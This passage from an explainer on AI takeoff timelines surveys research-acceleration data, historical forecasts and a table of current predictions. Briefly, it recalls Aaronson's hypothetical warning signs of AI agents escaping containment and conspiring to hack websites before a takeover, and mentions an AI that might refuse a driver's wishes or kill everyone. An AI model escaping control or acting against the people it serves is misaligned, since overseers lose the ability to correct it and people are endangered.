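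OpenAI's agents succeeded at real research tasks much more often in October than in March. But Naam pays more attention to how long a task can be before success drops below 80%. On that measure, he read OpenAI's figures as flat in September and saw only slow growth by November. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because they have to be graded mechanically.

An agent that often fails can still help researchers who check its work, but it can't take over the research, because mistakes would build up faster than anyone could find them. OpenAI's data therefore fit METR's observation that AI speeds up Anthropic mainly by helping people. They fit less well with the size of the effect METR found, because OpenAI's staff also have excellent models and use them heavily.

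The two companies may really differ. If Anthropic was catching up, its index would have risen faster than OpenAI's even with equally useful AI. Its researchers may also have better internal models, or have moved earlier to working through agents. But the measurements also differ. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has. If Anthropic published success rates on its own employees' tasks, scored the same way as OpenAI's, they would show whether its index rose faster because of better research or mainly because of better test results. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

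## How predictions on both sides have fared, and where forecasts stand

People have tried to predict when superhuman machines will arrive for more than sixty years, usually from evidence as ambiguous as the AI companies' figures. Early believers expected these machines too soon, and many of their critics later found that AI was improving much faster than they had thought possible.

### Dates that came too early

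Good wrote in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody came close. Moravec's failed forecast is more instructive because its main premise came true. In 1988 he expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by 2010. He later raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold and expected affordable machines that powerful in the 2020s. The fastest computer of 2012 exceeded even the higher estimate by a factor of about a hundred, yet no program running on it had anything like human intelligence.

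In a 1993 essay quoted by Naam, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", a deadline that passed in 2023. His wider range, from 2005 to 2030, is still open. AI systems now prove theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove, but people still direct AI research, so whether Vinge was right may depend on how broad an AI's abilities must be to count as superhuman intelligence.

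Kurzweil's predicted dates haven't arrived yet. In an email published in Marcus's *clarification from ray kurzweil* (2024), he kept to his 2029 date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. He added that writing as well as the best human poets is a higher bar and might take longer.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks far more plausible than it did in 2005, though he was wrong about how developers would get there. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain, but developers got it by training networks on human writing. If the 2029 forecast turns out right, it will only weakly support his method. It will support his 2045 date for the singularity even less, which he based on how much computing power $1,000 would buy.

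### Aaronson's five reasons

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist now at the University of Texas at Austin, took the opposite view. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), he guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia". He doubted that the singularity would come before 2045, or even before 2300, and gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about it.

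Aaronson's most important reason came from his own field, computer science. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. Computer scientists can state this question exactly, but they have no idea how to prove the answer. Researchers in this position learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. Aaronson thought that human-level AI depended on many such questions, all still open, so nobody could say anything useful about how far away it was.

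Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". Powered flight and atomic energy, he wrote, looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a hundred years away, and still did when they were five years away. This is the better argument. If nobody can see the summit, it might be close, and Aaronson's premise supports a very wide range of dates, not a guess of centuries. (The same ignorance should have restrained Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had expected an intelligence explosion around 2020.)

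Developers also turned out not to need answers to the open questions first, and made progress by trying things. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson says researchers still don't understand deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, well enough to predict which abilities will emerge at which scale.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The conjecture is that computing the permanent, a particular calculation on a grid of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Computer scientists have regarded this as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. If the proofs are right, AI has answered the kind of easier question that Aaronson advised people to look for, though P versus NP remains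 open.

Aaronson also argued that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong one. He asked for any pre-1950 forecast about the twenty-first century that didn't now seem mostly quaint. His argument has held up well, since Kurzweil's plan to build AI by scanning brains now looks quaint too. But unexpected developments brought capable AI sooner, so expecting surprises isn't a reason to expect delay.

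Two of Aaronson's reasons have little to do with when the singularity might happen. One was that other people were already thinking about it, so he could do more good elsewhere. The other was the Doomsday Argument, which holds that if civilizations usually grow exponentially until they destroy themselves, most people who ever live are born shortly before the end, so we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves there. Aaronson took this as a check on optimism about a long and glorious future. The argument isn't evidence that superhuman AI is distant, since an AI that killed everyone in 2030 would also fit it.

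His last reason was his own experience. At twelve he tried to write a program that could pass the Turing test, and got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. He later programmed football-playing robots at Cornell and studied machine learning at Berkeley. He came away thinking the field was exciting but nowhere near repeating what evolution had done in a billion years.

This reason failed completely. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reprints a comment in which he admits that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had considered it one of the stupidest ideas he'd ever heard that human-level AI would emerge once computers had as many cycles as a brain. He used to explain that somebody would also have to work out what to do with the cycles, which could take centuries.

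In *On being wrong about AI*, Scott Aaronson says that he failed to foresee recent progress in AI, as did most AI experts. He thought Kurzweil's predictions were too absurdly precise to come from a sound method, and even with hindsight he knows of no principle that should have led him to the right answer. He changed his mind once he saw the evidence during the pandemic, and went to work at OpenAI.

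In the 2008 essay, Aaronson doubted that future AI would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He argued that beyond a certain threshold, any computer can simulate any other, only faster or slower, so at worst we could follow history "by playing it in extreme slow motion". A recent case shows how slow that might be. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge says Anthropic's models have proved the generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading the proof at a line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Aaronson may be right that people could understand such a thing in principle, but they couldn't steer events that moved that fast.

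By September 2026, Aaronson thought the warning signs had arrived. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical computer scientists, himself included, used to say there would be signs before an AI took over the world from a hacker's basement. AI agents might escape containment and conspire to hack websites, for example, or solve the most famous problems in mathematics, and that would be the time to panic. He now says "the wild prophecies have come true" and has no patience with people who invent a new test each time AI passes the old one. The sceptics were right that signs would come before any takeover, and everyone could see them.

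### What became of the other sceptics

Steven Pinker, the cognitive psychologist, said in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that being able to imagine something doesn't make it likely, and listed jetpacks and underwater cities among the futures that never came. He also said that processing power isn't pixie dust, a phrase Aaronson used too. Both were right that processing power wasn't enough by itself, since computers also needed data and training methods. But they greatly underestimated how much fairly simple methods would improve with more computing power. Pinker gave no date, so nobody can say when his forecast would fail.

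Allen and Greaves forecast that the singularity won't come by 2045. Nineteen years remain, but one of their arguments no longer holds. According to AI Impacts' outline, they thought AI research was far from building the equivalent of a brain from scratch and wasn't improving exponentially. The length of tasks that models can do has since grown exponentially for years. Their doubts about understanding or copying the brain still look sound, though AI developers turned out not to need either.

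In 2014 Naam gave three reasons not to expect strong AI soon: nobody knew how to build it, nobody had much incentive to, and it would raise ethical problems that would deter investors. He was thinking of sentient AI, with feelings and a will of its own, and asked who would want a car that might refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. He correctly predicted a large market for AI secretaries that could follow complicated instructions without being sentient, but wrongly assumed that companies would therefore not pursue general ability.

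Companies now openly pursue automated AI research. Clark notes in *Import AI 455* that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million for this purpose. Naam's other argument, that designing better minds gets harder too quickly for a takeoff, doesn't depend on incentives and is still open.

Hofstadter has changed his mind more than any of them. He once argued against Kurzweil that a tendency isn't a law, and he thought AI rivaling people was very far off. In a 2023 interview, he said that recent progress had shaken his deepest beliefs and that he feared AI would soon leave humanity behind. His old objection still holds, since a trend that has continued so far can still break, but it was never a reason to expect the trend to break early.

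In 2025, Chollet said he had shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI from about ten years to five. But he has continued to argue against an intelligence explosion, writing in posts in March 2026 that intelligence has a ceiling.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Individual cases can mislead because people remember striking successes and embarrassing failures, so surveys, in which everyone answers the same questions beforehand, are fairer. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits 352 AI experts, surveyed in 2016 by the AI researcher Katja Grace, with foreseeing advances that almost everyone else missed. Their median estimate was that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do that at the end of 2022. An error of about four years is respectable for a forecast ten years ahead in this field, though the estimate was too late.

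The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found larger errors in a tournament it held in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6% on average, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

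These studies justify revising forecasts towards faster progress on benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about wider effects, because companies train their models to do well on benchmarks. A forecaster could greatly underestimate AI's progress in mathematics contests and still be about right on when it will do a whole job. Naam now argues that even the well-informed forecasts greatly overestimate the speed of progress on real research tasks.

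The best-known successful forecast came from the side that expects the singularity soon. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, described what AI would be like each year until 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls his forecast almost entirely right and lists three mistakes: the United States restricted chip exports to China earlier than he predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't come. The blog's author was working with Kokotajlo on his next scenario, AI 2027, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check whether and when these three things happened.

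Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates repeatedly. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, an intelligence explosion begins in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December update, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier after coding agents improved faster than the group expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again in August.

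Then METR published its report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the report implies AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. If METR is right, the first stages of an explosion came faster than the people most worried about one had expected.

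Forecasters are right to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but a median that moves three years later one winter and three years earlier the next autumn should come with very wide error bars. thezvi thinks many people should have updated their views months before METR's report, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration all along.

### Where forecasts stand

Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They define SAR roughly as the point at which a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the best human experts at virtually everything, will arrive before 2028.

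One of their methods extends the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, along a straight line and reaches SAR in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

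Most of these methods assume that Anthropic's recent pace is real and will last, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Ord is right that the underlying trend is only 1.4 times as steep as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI made progress 1.32 times as fast, almost exactly the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. That would leave very little to explain and make the case for moving SAR from 2030 to 2027 much weaker.

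Cotra reaches an earlier date with a simpler argument. If better AI speeds up researchers, who then build still better AI, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding, so it is a weaker claim than a prediction that it will.

According to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), Christiano gives about a one-third chance of AI far beyond human ability within a year if development continues at the present pace. He had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September and was speaking for himself. He cited METR's report and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month, which he said would have made a very productive decade.

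Christiano's forecast doesn't fit well with his earlier one. In 2018 he predicted a "slow takeoff", which he defined as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economy still takes well over a decade to double. Superintelligence in 2027 would leave little time for the gradual build-up he expected, though it wouldn't immediately refute his prediction, because the economy might take years to respond.

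Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines one of the most testable forecasts, Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would exist by early 2027. Such a system would, among other things, be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer as a person does.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
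|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI far beyond human ability | About one-third within a year |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
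| Kurzweil, June 2024 | Any cognitive task an educated human can do | By 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April to May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
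| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts, about 1,800 for the easier question and 1,900 for the harder one. The four-year gap between its two dates comes mainly from the definitions, since the harder question requires a robot with good hands. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the expert panel gave a median chance of 80%. Their forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

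The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two answers should nearly agree. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast before they read the question.

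But different definitions can't explain the largest gap in the table. TED-AI is a stricter standard than the institute's AGI because it must outperform the best experts, not just nine in ten professionals. Anyone who gives TED-AI an even chance of arriving before 2028 must therefore give the institute's AGI at least the same chance, yet the panel's median is two decades later.

This gap exists partly because the panel answered in the spring, before METR's report and most of the year's mathematical results. The rest is disagreement about whether success on tasks that a computer can grade will soon carry over to messy work. The forecast dates are close among people who expect it to. thezvi uses the same definition of SAR and the same evidence as the AI Futures Project, and differs from it mainly over whether 2027 is slightly more or slightly less likely than not.

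Most people who worry about AI are more cautious than Christiano or Cotra. Mother Jones reports that even in the AI safety community, the consensus is that the extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

### Claims that it has already begun

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He described a gradual process in which wonders become routine and each step looks manageable to the people living through it. He called scientists' use of AI a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He also predicted that systems able to work out new insights would arrive in 2026, which the mathematical results appear to confirm. In January 2026 Elon Musk posted that "we have entered the Singularity", in reply to a software founder who had finished more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous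 ten years.

In May, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of a "coding singularity", meaning that AI had transformed the writing of software. The best score on SWE-Bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. AI was weaker at the parts of research that need judgement, and when AI agents trained small models further, they improved them about half as much as human researchers had. He thinks this may be enough, because most progress in AI comes from scaling up a working system, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which takes few brilliant ideas. He didn't expect AI to build its own successor without people in 2026.

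Altman, Musk and Clark were therefore describing faster programming and research, with people still in charge. That could be the start of Good's intelligence explosion, but a sudden gain in programmers' productivity doesn't prove that one has begun.

Aaronson used the word more carefully. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026) quotes a blog post from late November in which he says the past week was "very much like I would've always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity". Questions that had stood for generations were getting plain answers instead of gradual clues. A researcher had just used AI to help prove a theorem about quantum computing that would have been one of the top results of 2025, and Aaronson had to remind himself that it had happened. He hoped the singularity would "merely" be one for people who work on hard mathematical problems. Such a singularity is easiest to imagine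 in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment.
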